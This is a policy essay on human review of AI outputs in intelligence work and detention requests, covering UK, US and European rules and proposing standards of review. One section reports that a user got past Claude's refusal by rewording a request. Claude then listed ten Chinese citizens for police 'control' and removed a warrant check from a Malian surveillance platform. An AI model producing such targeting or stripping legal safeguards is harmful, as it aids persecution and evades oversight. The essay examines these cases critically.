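Part 4 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 sets data protection rules specifically for MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Section 96 prohibits these services from making a decision entirely by automated means if it significantly affects someone, unless the law requires or authorises the decision, the person consents, or the decision relates to a contract. When a service relies on legal authorisation, section 97 requires it to notify the person, who then has a month to ask the service to reconsider or to make a new decision that involves a human.

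The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed which decisions count as automated. For most organisations, and for the police, the test is now whether a decision had *meaningful* human involvement. The intelligence services have an easier test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. If R.'s case were British, the deciding officer could approve the request without reading beyond the first line, and section 96 would not apply, because the officer had the opportunity to reject it.

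The 2025 Act also lets ministers designate joint work by the police and an intelligence service, so that Part 4 governs the police's part of the work too. A joint counter-terrorism team could then operate under the weaker test, while police working alone would have to show meaningful involvement.

A service can also set aside sections 96 and 97 when this is necessary to safeguard national security. A minister may sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence of that need, and the certificate can describe the data in general terms and cover data not yet collected. Anyone directly affected may appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. To appeal, R. would first have to learn that a British service had processed the data. The service must still process data lawfully when the exemption applies.

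Privacy International concluded more broadly, in its November 2026 report on the British agencies, that they can be exempted from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It also found serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on how the agencies intercept communications and collect data in bulk. These findings concern what the law permits, not how often the agencies rely on an exemption. The group recommends prohibiting some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. Such a ban would do little for R. if Parliament kept the present definition of automated decision-making, because the agencies could avoid the ban by giving a single officer the chance to say no.

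### The American framework of October 2024

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued rules for AI in national security systems, the computer systems that American agencies use for intelligence, military and classified work. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised rights such as free speech, or to make the final determination of someone's immigration status. It also barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers that it was.

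The rule about warnings was probably still in force in the spring of 2026, when an analyst sent the AI-generated report on the Chinese ship up the chain of command. The report may have been based solely on the chatbot's answer. If so, circulating it without a warning would have broken the rule.

Other uses were "high-impact", and agencies could continue them if they followed minimum practices. These included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat to inform decisions that could affect the person's liberty. AI only had to control or "significantly influence" the outcome for a use to qualify, so an officer's signature would not have taken R.'s case out of the framework. R.'s nationality would not have done so either, because this category was not limited to Americans.

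The minimum practices began with a written assessment of the system's purpose, data and likely failures. Agencies had to test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Operators needed training in how the system could fail, and agencies had to develop ways to reduce overreliance on it. They also had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions", with clear accountability and a way to refer difficult cases to senior leaders.

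The phrase "and/or" meant that one agency could have had an officer examine every recommendation, while another supervised the system as a whole and checked a few outputs each month. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year at a time, for instance if a practice would unacceptably impede critical operations. The chief AI officer had to justify the waiver in writing and report it within three days to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser. The framework gave R. no right to sue if an agency ignored it.

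### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

President Trump replaced this policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the 2024 framework, but that framework was written to carry out a section of Biden's memorandum, so the rescission appears to cover it too, including its lists of prohibited and high-impact uses and its minimum practices.

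The new memorandum still requires agencies to follow the Constitution and the law. It prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations. Its specific references to privacy and civil liberties concern American citizens, or the United States' own protections, so they offer R. little protection if R. is a foreigner abroad.

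Systems must also be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An agency could meet that definition even if it found the mistake and corrected the system only after the foreign police had arrested R. The phrase "human oversight" appears only once, in a passage criticising America's competitors for using AI with little regard for such oversight.

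The published memorandum therefore does not explicitly require a person to review an AI recommendation before an intelligence agency acts on it. It makes senior officials answerable for the agency's use of AI, which may lead them to require a review, but it leaves that choice to them or to later rules.

Some of those rules were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. By then, the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had to issue a policy on AI governance, including reporting requirements. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported that the committee had only just been re-established. A classified annex was due by the same date, and agencies then had to update their own policies and review them every year. Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI were due a month later. Any of these documents could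 require human review, but R.'s lawyers would not be able to read a requirement in the annex.

The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. A supplier might therefore put its contract at risk by blocking its model from working without a human check.

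Commentators agreed on the direction of the change, which Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argued that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That may be too harsh if the later policy restores some of the old practices, but it fairly describes how little the June text does to turn those principles into procedures.

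### The rules for civilian agencies, and the statutes that remain

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Under NSPM-11, the later policy should be as consistent with such rules as is appropriate, so they are the best public guide to what intelligence agencies may eventually have to do.

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, which avoids the difficulty with "solely" in European law. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a copy of the memo in a database of AI laws, lists the uses that officials should presume to be high-impact. Several would apply to the work on R.'s file if a civilian agency did it, including identifying criminal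 suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals seeking entry, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, have an independent reviewer examine the impact assessment, and ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use. Agencies must also give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". If a system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it, unless it has a waiver or is running a small pilot. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance. But appeals happen after the decision, and the memorandum does not explicitly require human review of every recommendation beforehand.

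OMB exempted the intelligence agencies from these practices, though a footnote in its memorandum M-25-21 encourages the agencies to follow them. The memorandum also excludes AI used as part of a national security system, whichever agency operates it. The American bureau that deals with Interpol is part of the Justice Department, so M-25-21 could cover an AI tool the bureau used to prepare a red notice. If the bureau instead received a finished assessment from an intelligence agency, the tool that produced it would be exempt.

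Congress has imposed a few duties that a presidential memorandum cannot revoke. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) reproduces a December 2025 law that requires every intelligence agency to track and evaluate its AI's performance, including its accuracy (broadly, its efficacy), fairness and lawfulness. An earlier statute, in the text on congress.wiki, required the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models. An agency that took these duties seriously would learn how often its model confused two people with the same name, but the duties would not require it to check whether the model had confused R. with someone else.

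Intelligence agencies' general standards for written analysis also require analysts to describe their sources, explain uncertainty and separate information from judgement. These standards apply whether or not AI helped to write an assessment, and they would make the page about R. easier to review. But they regulate the analysis, and a hurried message to a foreign service may not count as a formal analytic product.

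### The Council of Europe's convention and the right to liberty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires governments that join to provide effective procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects people's human rights. Each government decides how to do this, and the convention does not require a human decision in every case. It needed five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to take effect.

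Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. In practice, it adds no new procedure for R., but it reaffirms existing human rights obligations.

Those obligations can be stronger than the AI rules. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the only grounds on which a state may detain someone, and national security alone is not one of them. A government can suspend the article only in war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Detaining a suspect to bring them before a court requires reasonable suspicion, whether it is based on a witness's statement or a language model's output.

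A state that asks another state to arrest someone may itself be responsible for the arrest. In *Stephens v. Malta (No. 1)* (2009), Spanish police had detained a man at Malta's request, on a warrant from a Maltese court that had no power to issue it. The European Court of Human Rights found that Malta had violated his right to liberty. But Malta had made a formal extradition request. An intelligence service that told a foreign partner only that a dangerous courier was on a certain flight would argue that the partner had made its own decision to detain the courier.

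The table sets out the main rules side by side.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Does it bind an intelligence service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU passenger data directive | Automated match in airline records | Individual review by a person | It limits the service's use of these records |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing, with a significant effect | No such decision, with exceptions | Not in national security work |
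| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Decision based solely on automated processing, with an adverse or significant effect | Prohibition unless a law provides safeguards | No, but it binds the police who make the arrest |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk use | A system people can oversee and override, from December 2027 at the earliest | Not if the system is exclusively for national security |
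| UK Data Protection Act, Part 4 | Nobody could accept, reject or influence the decision | Prohibition, with exceptions | Yes, unless national security requires an exemption |
| US framework of 2024 | AI significantly influences a listed outcome | Testing, training, and human consideration or oversight | Yes, until June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | AI use in national security | Accountable leaders and controllable systems | Yes, but with no explicit duty to review each recommendation |
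| M-25-21 | AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | Human oversight, and appeals when appropriate | No, only encouragement |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Significant effect on human rights | Effective procedural safeguards | Each state may exclude national security |

### Should intelligence services be exempt?

Secrecy is the most persuasive reason for an exemption. Ordinary data protection law lets people ask what an organisation knows about them and how it reached a decision. If R. is a courier, answering such a request would warn the armed group that someone is reading its messages, and might expose the partner service's source. Even a public list of the AI systems a service uses could help its targets avoid them.

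But this is an argument against telling R., and a service can review R.'s file without telling anyone outside. A deciding officer with the right clearance can read the same intercepts as the analyst. The British Act allows for this distinction, because a service may set aside a provision only when national security requires an exemption from that particular provision. A service might well need to withhold the notice that section 97 requires, but it is much harder to see why secrecy would ever require a decision with no human involvement. The EU's exclusions are broader and set aside the whole law.

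The European exclusions have a different justification, because member states never gave the EU power over national security. That explains why the EU did not write the rules, but it gives member states no reason not to write their own. A national parliament would be wrong to cite the AI Act's exemption as proof that such work needs no regulation, since the exemption only reflects the limits of the EU's authority.

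Governments also argue that rules slow them down. The White House complained that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that held back adoption while competitors developed their own systems. Part of this complaint is reasonable. The 2024 framework required an impact assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, an independent evaluation before an agency could use a high-impact system, so a service might wait months for a useful translation tool. The delay can also harm innocent people if, in the meantime, an overworked linguist takes a joke in a cousin's message seriously.

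However, the time it takes to approve a system is separate from the time it takes to review one recommendation. The EU's passenger units must review each match individually while flights are on their way. Airlines send the records one or two days before departure and again when boarding closes, so staff often have hours rather than weeks. Their work is easier than the deciding officer's, because a booking has a few fixed fields while R.'s file has intercepted messages in another language. Even so, the passenger units' work suggests that a law can require individual review without preventing urgent action.

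Some cases will be more urgent than R.'s. If a service learns that a passenger may have a bomb and the plane leaves in ten minutes, it should not have to wait for a linguist's report. A law can allow the service to send a warning immediately, provided that someone completes the review within a few hours and withdraws the warning if it was wrong. Exempting every request because a few are urgent would remove the review even when there is time for it.

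Intelligence services can also point out that they already have overseers. British services need a judge's approval for many interception warrants, and a special tribunal hears complaints against them. Inspectors general and congressional committees oversee American agencies. More rules might only duplicate this oversight, and people without security clearance could not enforce them.

Most of that oversight happens too early or too late to help R. A judge who approves the interception of a phone can't know what a language model will later conclude from the calls. An inspector may find the mistake in next year's sample of files, after R. has spent several weeks in a foreign prison. The existing overseers could enforce a duty of human review, since they have the clearance and can demand the records, but a rule would first have to create that duty.

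The 2024 framework is some evidence that a government can write such a rule for intelligence work. It had classified annexes where needed, waivers for operational emergencies, and no right for outsiders to sue. It is weaker evidence that the rule would work, because agencies had to begin following the minimum practices in April 2025 and the framework was no longer in effect by June 2026. That left little time to learn whether the practices prevented mistakes or mainly produced paperwork.

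## Which actions need a person's own decision

A service that had someone check every output of a language model would lose most of the time the model saved, but if it checked nothing, R. could go to prison because of a bad translation. It is better to choose which outputs to check by first considering what would happen to the person concerned if the output were wrong. Most laws on automated decisions instead distinguish cases by how much a human took part, but an officer can take part in a decision without opening the file.

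### Five questions for sorting actions

A service can sort its uses of a model by asking five questions about each action:

1. How severe would the harm be? Extra questions at an airport might cost R. an hour, while a month in a foreign cell could cost R. a job.
2. Can anyone undo it? A service can correct its own database in minutes, but nobody can give R. the month back.
3. Can the person contest it in time? R. doesn't know that the assessment exists, so R. can't object until after the arrest.
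4. Does the service keep control of what follows? It can withdraw a detention request, but by then the foreign police may have copied R.'s phone or opened their own case.
5. Is the model's output the only basis for the action? If so, a reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers how severe an action's effects are and whether the AI's output is a main basis for it, but not whether the action can be reversed or who controls it. These last two factors matter more for an arrest by another country's police than for a benefit payment, which the agency can restore itself.

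If a mistake would do little harm, it is enough for someone to check a random sample of outputs while staff use the rest as they are. If someone could lose their liberty or safety because of a mistake, a person has to review the output before anyone acts on it. Harms such as a refused visa or repeated searches at the border fall between these extremes. For those, a service should require human review if nobody could undo the harm, if the affected person couldn't contest it in time, or if the service would lose control of what followed.

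A reviewer should not approve a detention request if the model's conclusion is its only basis. Suppose the reviewer deletes that conclusion from R.'s file and finds nothing else that would justify the request. The reviewer should then reject the request, even if the assessment is well written.

Some AI outputs, such as predictions about a particular person, should not count towards a decision because no reviewer could check them against the file. In 2019 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a tool called Hurricane Score to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE has since retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). An agency can test whether people who score five abscond more often than people who score one, but no document will show whether a particular person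 would abscond.

The file should also omit the model's verdict on a question that the law leaves to an official's judgement, such as whether a foreign government is prosecuting someone for their politics. The official may still read every document the model found on the subject.

| Action | What decides the class | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a document so that an analyst can decide whether to read on | Little harm, and the original is still available | Spot checks |
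| Sorting tips from the public by subject | Little harm if staff read a tip before acting on it | Spot checks |
| Confirming that two records concern the same person | Every later step depends on it | Human review first |
| Adding a name to a watchlist that other countries use | The service loses control of the entry | Human review first |
| Labelling someone a terrorist | Severe harm, hard to undo once others copy the label | Human review first |
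| Requesting detention | Severe and irreversible harm, outside the service's control | Human review first, and independent grounds |
| Judging whether a charge is political | Nobody can check the verdict against the file | Model's verdict does not count |
| Judging the risk of torture after transfer | Nobody can check the verdict, and the harm is irreversible | Model's verdict does not count |

An output can change class when someone puts it to a new use. A rough translation of the cousin's message about sweets needs only spot checks while an analyst uses it to choose which conversations a linguist should read. Once the service cites the message as evidence that R. is a courier, someone who knows the language has to review the translation.

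The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has a tool that fits the spot-check class. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's public inventory of AI uses, describes a language model that writes a short English summary of each tip from the public and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts see the summary before they review the details. DHS rates this use as not high-impact, which seems right as long as analysts go on to read the tip. If officers began making arrests based on the summaries, the software would need human review.

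Spot checks should include material that the model set aside as unimportant, since nobody will otherwise look at it. A service can also use them to set a rough upper limit on its error rate. If 300 randomly chosen outputs contain no serious error, the service can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such outputs contain one.

### Where relying on the model alone is unacceptable

A detention request does badly on severity, reversal, contest and control. Each side may also trust the other to check the evidence, so that nobody checks it. The service may assume that the foreign police will look into the case before they arrest R., while the police may assume that the service looked into it before writing to them. If the service only forwarded a model's draft, both assumptions are wrong.

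Identity needs a separate check because the rest of the file can look sound even when the identification is wrong. If the evidence against the real courier is strong, a reviewer who studies it carefully but accepts the model's match between the courier and R. will be confident in a case against the wrong person.

Agencies sometimes start using identity tools before safeguards are ready. ICE agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, in May 2025. In January 2026, ICE had still not finished an impact assessment or set up a way to appeal, according to the DHS inventory cited in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). By July, DHS had filled in most such gaps for its high-impact tools.

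The word "terrorist" causes another problem, because governments define it differently and a model will often adopt whichever definition its instructions contain. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a Chinese state security bureau that used Claude to write daily briefings. The briefings labelled Uyghur advocacy as adjacent to terrorism, in keeping with the bureau's own vocabulary. Other services may copy such a label into their lists without the reasoning behind it, and correcting the first list won't correct the copies.

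Judging whether a charge is political falls mostly to the country that receives the request. Interpol's constitution bars it from political cases, and extradition treaties commonly let a state refuse when a charge is a pretext. But a government that wants to punish an opponent can charge them with an ordinary crime such as fraud. The signs of a pretext are usually outside the court papers. For example, the charge may have come a month before an election, or nobody else who did the same thing may have been prosecuted. A model can collect facts like these, but its conclusion may depend on whose accounts it draws on, and a government can publish far more about an exile than the exile can in reply.

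The UN Convention against Torture forbids states from sending anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that they would be in danger of torture. The rule has no exception for dangerous people. Evidence is hard to get because the officials responsible hide what they do, and a country with no reported torture may have no journalists able to report it. A model that summarised the published material could wrongly treat the lack of reports as evidence of safety. The risk also varies between prisoners. If a government promises to treat R. well, someone has to judge whether it will keep the promise.

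Hackett and Comninos, detention specialists at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue that international humanitarian law requires humans to make legal determinations, because the law places its obligations on people and on the states or armed groups they represent. Their argument concerns detention in armed conflict, so it doesn't automatically cover an arrest at a peacetime airport. They also accept that officials may use a model's recommendations. Excluding the model's verdict on torture goes further than they do, but an official who has read "low risk" will find it hard to judge the question as if they hadn't.

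### What Anthropic found in China and Mali

Some officials already use language models to choose people for coercive treatment. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes three linked operations in China. In one, a user asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but after the user reworded the request, it named ten private citizens as targets for "control". It sorted them into categories that included intercepting people before they could file a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

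Anthropic could see the requests and the answers, so the list of ten is well established. The user's identity is less certain. Anthropic describes the user as a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another, and links the user to an account it believes belonged to a municipal cyber police unit. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* attributes the choice of targets to the Chinese government, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Anthropic does not say what happened to the ten people or whether any police force received the list.

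A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the component's warrant requirement at the user's request. Intelligence officers could then generate a dossier without having to cite any legal authority.

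Anthropic knows about this change because Claude did the engineering. The finished platform runs other models on local computers, so Anthropic presumably never saw the dossiers, and banning the consultant's account did not affect the deployed system. The company cites findings by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but it does not connect any of those detentions to the platform.

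Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the users misused, and outsiders can't check its records. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so they don't show how often this happens. The accounts are good evidence that a model can produce a list of people for the police to act against, and that a developer working alone can remove a legal check from a national system.

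Human review as usually described would not have protected the ten Chinese citizens, because the person who read the output was the one who had asked for it. The only obstacle was Claude's first refusal, which the user got past by rephrasing. Review by a colleague can catch a model's mistakes, but if officials intend to persecute someone, the check has to come from outside, which was the purpose of the Malian court order.

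### Arguments against mandatory review

There is enough time to review R.'s case. A linguist could read the cousin's conversation within an hour, and an officer could compare passport numbers in minutes. The delay from review becomes a serious problem when a service produces recommendations in bulk. Anthropic says another Chinese operation, which monitored religious groups, went from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. At 2,000 investigations a month, one operator working 160 hours a month would have less than five minutes for each.

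A review requirement would force such an office to hire more staff or investigate fewer people. That burden is reasonable for detention requests, because a service that can't find time to read a file has little justification for asking another country's police to detain someone. Better models might shorten each review by attaching the original passage to every claim, but they would also make recommendations easier to produce, so reviewers' total work could still grow.

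Reviewers can also reject correct recommendations and approve wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 10% are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 2% of the right ones, they prevent 50 wrongful requests and block 18 sound ones. If the model improves until only 1% are wrong, the same reviewers prevent 5 wrongful requests and block about 20 sound ones. These figures are invented, but on accuracy alone the case for review weakens as models improve.

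Two things limit this argument. The 5 and the 20 don't deserve equal weight, because a service can resubmit a sound request after finding more evidence, but nobody can reverse a wrongful detention. The argument also assumes the service knows that the model's error rate is 1%. The service may never learn whether the people it reported were really couriers, and an arrest doesn't confirm that they were, because the police may have made it because of the recommendation.

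Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a more fundamental objection: these policies have little basis in evidence, because the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Green argues that a review requirement can also do harm, by giving governments a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and making vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage it does. If R. spends a month in prison by mistake, for example, vendors and policymakers can blame the officer who signed.

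This argument is persuasive against treating review as a reason to approve a tool, but less persuasive against review itself. Even if reviewers catch only a third of wrongful detention requests, they spare those people from detention, as long as the service tested the model as strictly as it would have without reviewers. A service should therefore decide whether a model is accurate enough by assuming that reviewers will catch nothing, and still require review. Better models won't remove Green's concern and may make it worse, since an officer who has read 200 correct assessments in a row has little reason to open the next file.

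### Arguments for it

The argument from legal judgement doesn't depend on accuracy, so it would apply even to a nearly perfect model. But a government could accept legal responsibility for everything its model recommended without anyone reading the recommendations. To show that someone must look at each file, the argument also needs the premise that the law requires a judgement about the individual. The law usually requires one for detention. Reasonable suspicion concerns facts about one person, and Hackett and Comninos stress that interning a civilian under the Fourth Geneva Convention takes an individual determination.

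Hackett and Comninos also describe a "double black-box effect" for the detainee. The detaining authority may not fully understand how the model reached its recommendation, and it may withhold some of what it does understand for security reasons, so the detainee can't challenge reasons they aren't given. They conclude that a system that can't give meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with humanitarian law.

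Better models could partly weaken this argument. If a model linked each claim to a passage in the file, R.'s lawyer might have more to challenge than if an officer had written "based on long experience". But the secrecy would remain. R. can't point out before the arrest that the cousin was joking, and only a reviewer with access to the conversation could notice it on R.'s behalf.

Responsibility is another reason to involve a person. A court or an inspector can question an officer who approved a request, and an officer who knows this has a reason to be careful, because a bad decision could harm their career. Models don't face that consequence, however much they improve. But holding the officer responsible works only if they had the file and enough time to read it. Otherwise, as Green warns, the officer takes the blame for a decision that the model in effect made.

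A service could reasonably reduce its spot checks on translations as the error rate falls. It should not drop human review of detention requests for the same reason, because much of the case for that review does not depend on the error rate.

### Does a human reviewer make a tool low-impact?

DHS is an example of the problem Green describes. OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI apply only if the output is a principal basis for a significant decision. An agency can therefore avoid them by determining that a tool on OMB's presumed high-impact list doesn't meet that definition. According to FedScoop, in January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it had determined were not. For most of the 46, DHS argued that the tool only supported a decision.

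The best-known of them is ELITE, which Palantir built to help ICE officers find people to deport. DHS gives two reasons for its determination in the tool's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. It says that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and that officers review and validate them before deciding what to do.

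The tool's user guide suggests a broader role. According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, officers can fill a map with potential deportation targets, open a dossier on each person and see a confidence score for the person's address. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites press reports and officers' sworn testimony indicating that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas. If officers choose a neighbourhood because the map shows many targets there, checking one address doesn't review that choice. It also doesn't protect neighbours who were never on the map but are stopped by officers anyway.

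DHS could still be right on a narrow reading. It says ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants, so the maps and dossiers may come from ordinary software. An officer who opens the warrant and reads the address there is relying on the warrant. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that the public record contains little about the tool's accuracy, how agents learn to use it or what their review consists of. There are also doubts about who does the reviewing, because recruits could reportedly use ELITE before they had passed background checks (Loftus, 2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*).

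An agency cannot take an AI tool out of the high-impact class merely by asserting that a human reviews its output. Another part of the same government gives agencies this advice in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. The classification depends on whether the record shows that the official's independent judgement, rather than the AI output, supplied the justification. If officials approve outputs without examining the underlying documents, the output is a principal basis for the decision.

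Kupor's memo is about job applicants and doesn't bind DHS's law enforcement work, but it interprets the same OMB definition. It would be strange to apply a stricter test to rejecting a résumé than to sending officers to someone's home. DHS could meet the test by recording which documents officers opened and how often they rejected a lead.

Froude (2026) goes further in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, arguing that people can't review an output independently once they have seen it. But if any influence were enough to make an output a principal basis for a decision, almost every AI tool would qualify, and the category would no longer separate a spelling checker from a target list. Froude's example of surveillance towers on the border is more convincing. The towers alert agents when their software detects what is probably a person. DHS says the towers do nothing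 more, but agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely determine where they go. R.'s case is similar if the model picked R. out of thousands of passengers, because the deciding officer reviews only the name the model selected.

The dispute predates the present administration. In 2024 DHS first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then reduced the figure to 20% after downgrading several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. DHS downgraded more tools in the July 2026 inventory. FedScoop found that the border agency gave no reason for downgrading one of them, an identity tool for travellers, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. DHS also moved an airport screening tool up to high-impact.

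DHS's 2025 directive forbade staff to use AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement action, FedScoop reported. A revised directive, which took effect in September 2026, is mostly similar but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who objects that waivers require no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which may prevent the worst uses.

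### An exception for imminent danger

An exception for emergencies, such as a bomb warning minutes before take-off, needs much tighter limits than the DHS waiver. It should apply only when someone's life is in danger and the harm could happen before a reviewer finished. R.'s case doesn't qualify, because there are nine hours left and the assessment is that R. is a courier, not that R. is about to attack anyone.

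A case may seem urgent only because the model made a mistake. If a model misreads "Bring the sweets or we are all dead", both the accusation and the deadline come from that error. A person should therefore check the fact that makes the case urgent, even when there is no time to check anything else. If the evidence is one short message, someone could read the original to a linguist over the phone in a few minutes.

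The service should then ask for the least harmful step that would deal with the danger. Searching a bag or keeping a passenger off a flight may be enough, and both are easier to put right than an arrest. The service should state in the message that nobody has reviewed the evidence, and set a time when the request lapses unless the service confirms it. An automatic lapse is safer than a promise to withdraw a mistaken request, because people may forget to withdraw it on a busy night.

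A named officer should still approve each urgent request, and the service should count these requests. If one request in three goes out under the urgency exception, the service is using the exception as normal procedure and probably needs more reviewers on duty.

Even if the request has an expiry time, the foreign police may still hold R. under their own law after it lapses. The exception should therefore not cover requests to detain someone in a country whose police have a record of torturing prisoners. Police there could torture R. before a review cleared R. two hours later.

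## What the reviewer must be satisfied of

The service has time to review the request to hold R., and a mistaken arrest abroad would be serious enough to justify the effort. The service still has to set a standard of review, which tells the reviewer what to examine and how convinced to be before approving. Without one, an officer who glances at the page has followed the rules just as much as one who spends three hours on the file.

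### Four standards of review

The lightest standard requires only that the officer read the recommendation and sign it if nothing is obviously wrong. This check can catch a wrong flight date or a message addressed to the wrong country.

In a plausibility check, the officer reads the whole assessment and asks whether a sensible colleague could have reached the same conclusion. Caputo (2026) writes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American courts often do something similar when they examine the substance of an agency's decision, considering whether it is plausible rather than whether it is correct. But officials have usually worked through a decision before a court reviews it, and nobody has worked through R.'s file. Language models also write plausible text even when they are wrong.

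A reasoned review of the model's case requires the officer to open every source the assessment cites, check that it supports the claim, and write down why the conclusion follows. This exposes invented reports and passages that don't support what the model wrote. But the officer is still relying on the model's selection of evidence, and has no reason to look for the relative's joke about the grandmother's temper if the assessment doesn't cite it.

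In a fresh review, the officer decides from the underlying material and gives the model's conclusion no weight. For R., a linguist would read the whole conversation in the original language. The officer would compare the identifying details in the messages with those in the booking, then search for evidence that R. is not a courier. The times in this table are rough guesses for a file of that size.

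| Standard | What the reviewer reads | Errors it can catch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The recommendation | Obvious slips | A minute |
| Plausibility check | The whole assessment | Contradictions and gaps in the argument | 10 minutes |
| Reasoned review | The assessment and every source it cites | Invented citations, unsupported claims, some wrong matches | About an hour |
| Fresh review | The original material, including what the model left out | Also mistranslations, omissions and copied reports | Two to four hours |

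Even a fresh review will miss a good forgery, or a mistake in a database that both the model and the reviewer rely on.

### Which standard suits a detention request

A detention request should get a fresh review, because the evidence most likely to clear an innocent person is often evidence that the model left out. The officer need only read the original of every item on which the request depends and search separately for anything that contradicts it, rather than reread thousands of pages. Reasoned review is probably enough for a smaller task, such as confirming that two records concern the same person, because the reviewer has both records open and the model can't leave much out.

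The best argument for a lighter standard is based on accuracy. Suppose the model is right about 97% of such files, an officer working alone is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model will be right about 78% of the time, so an officer told to ignore it would be discarding the opinion more likely to be right.

That would be a strong objection if the officer's opinion replaced the model's, but the service can require the officer and the model to both recommend detention before it sends a request. In 100 files on real couriers and 100 on innocent people, the model alone would recommend detaining 3 innocent people and would miss 3 couriers. Requiring agreement reduces the wrongful detentions to 0.3 on average and raises the missed couriers to about 13. If a wrongful detention is nine times as bad as a missed courier, this halves the total harm. The advantage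 disappears if fewer than about 29% of the people in the files are innocent, and a service rarely knows that share.

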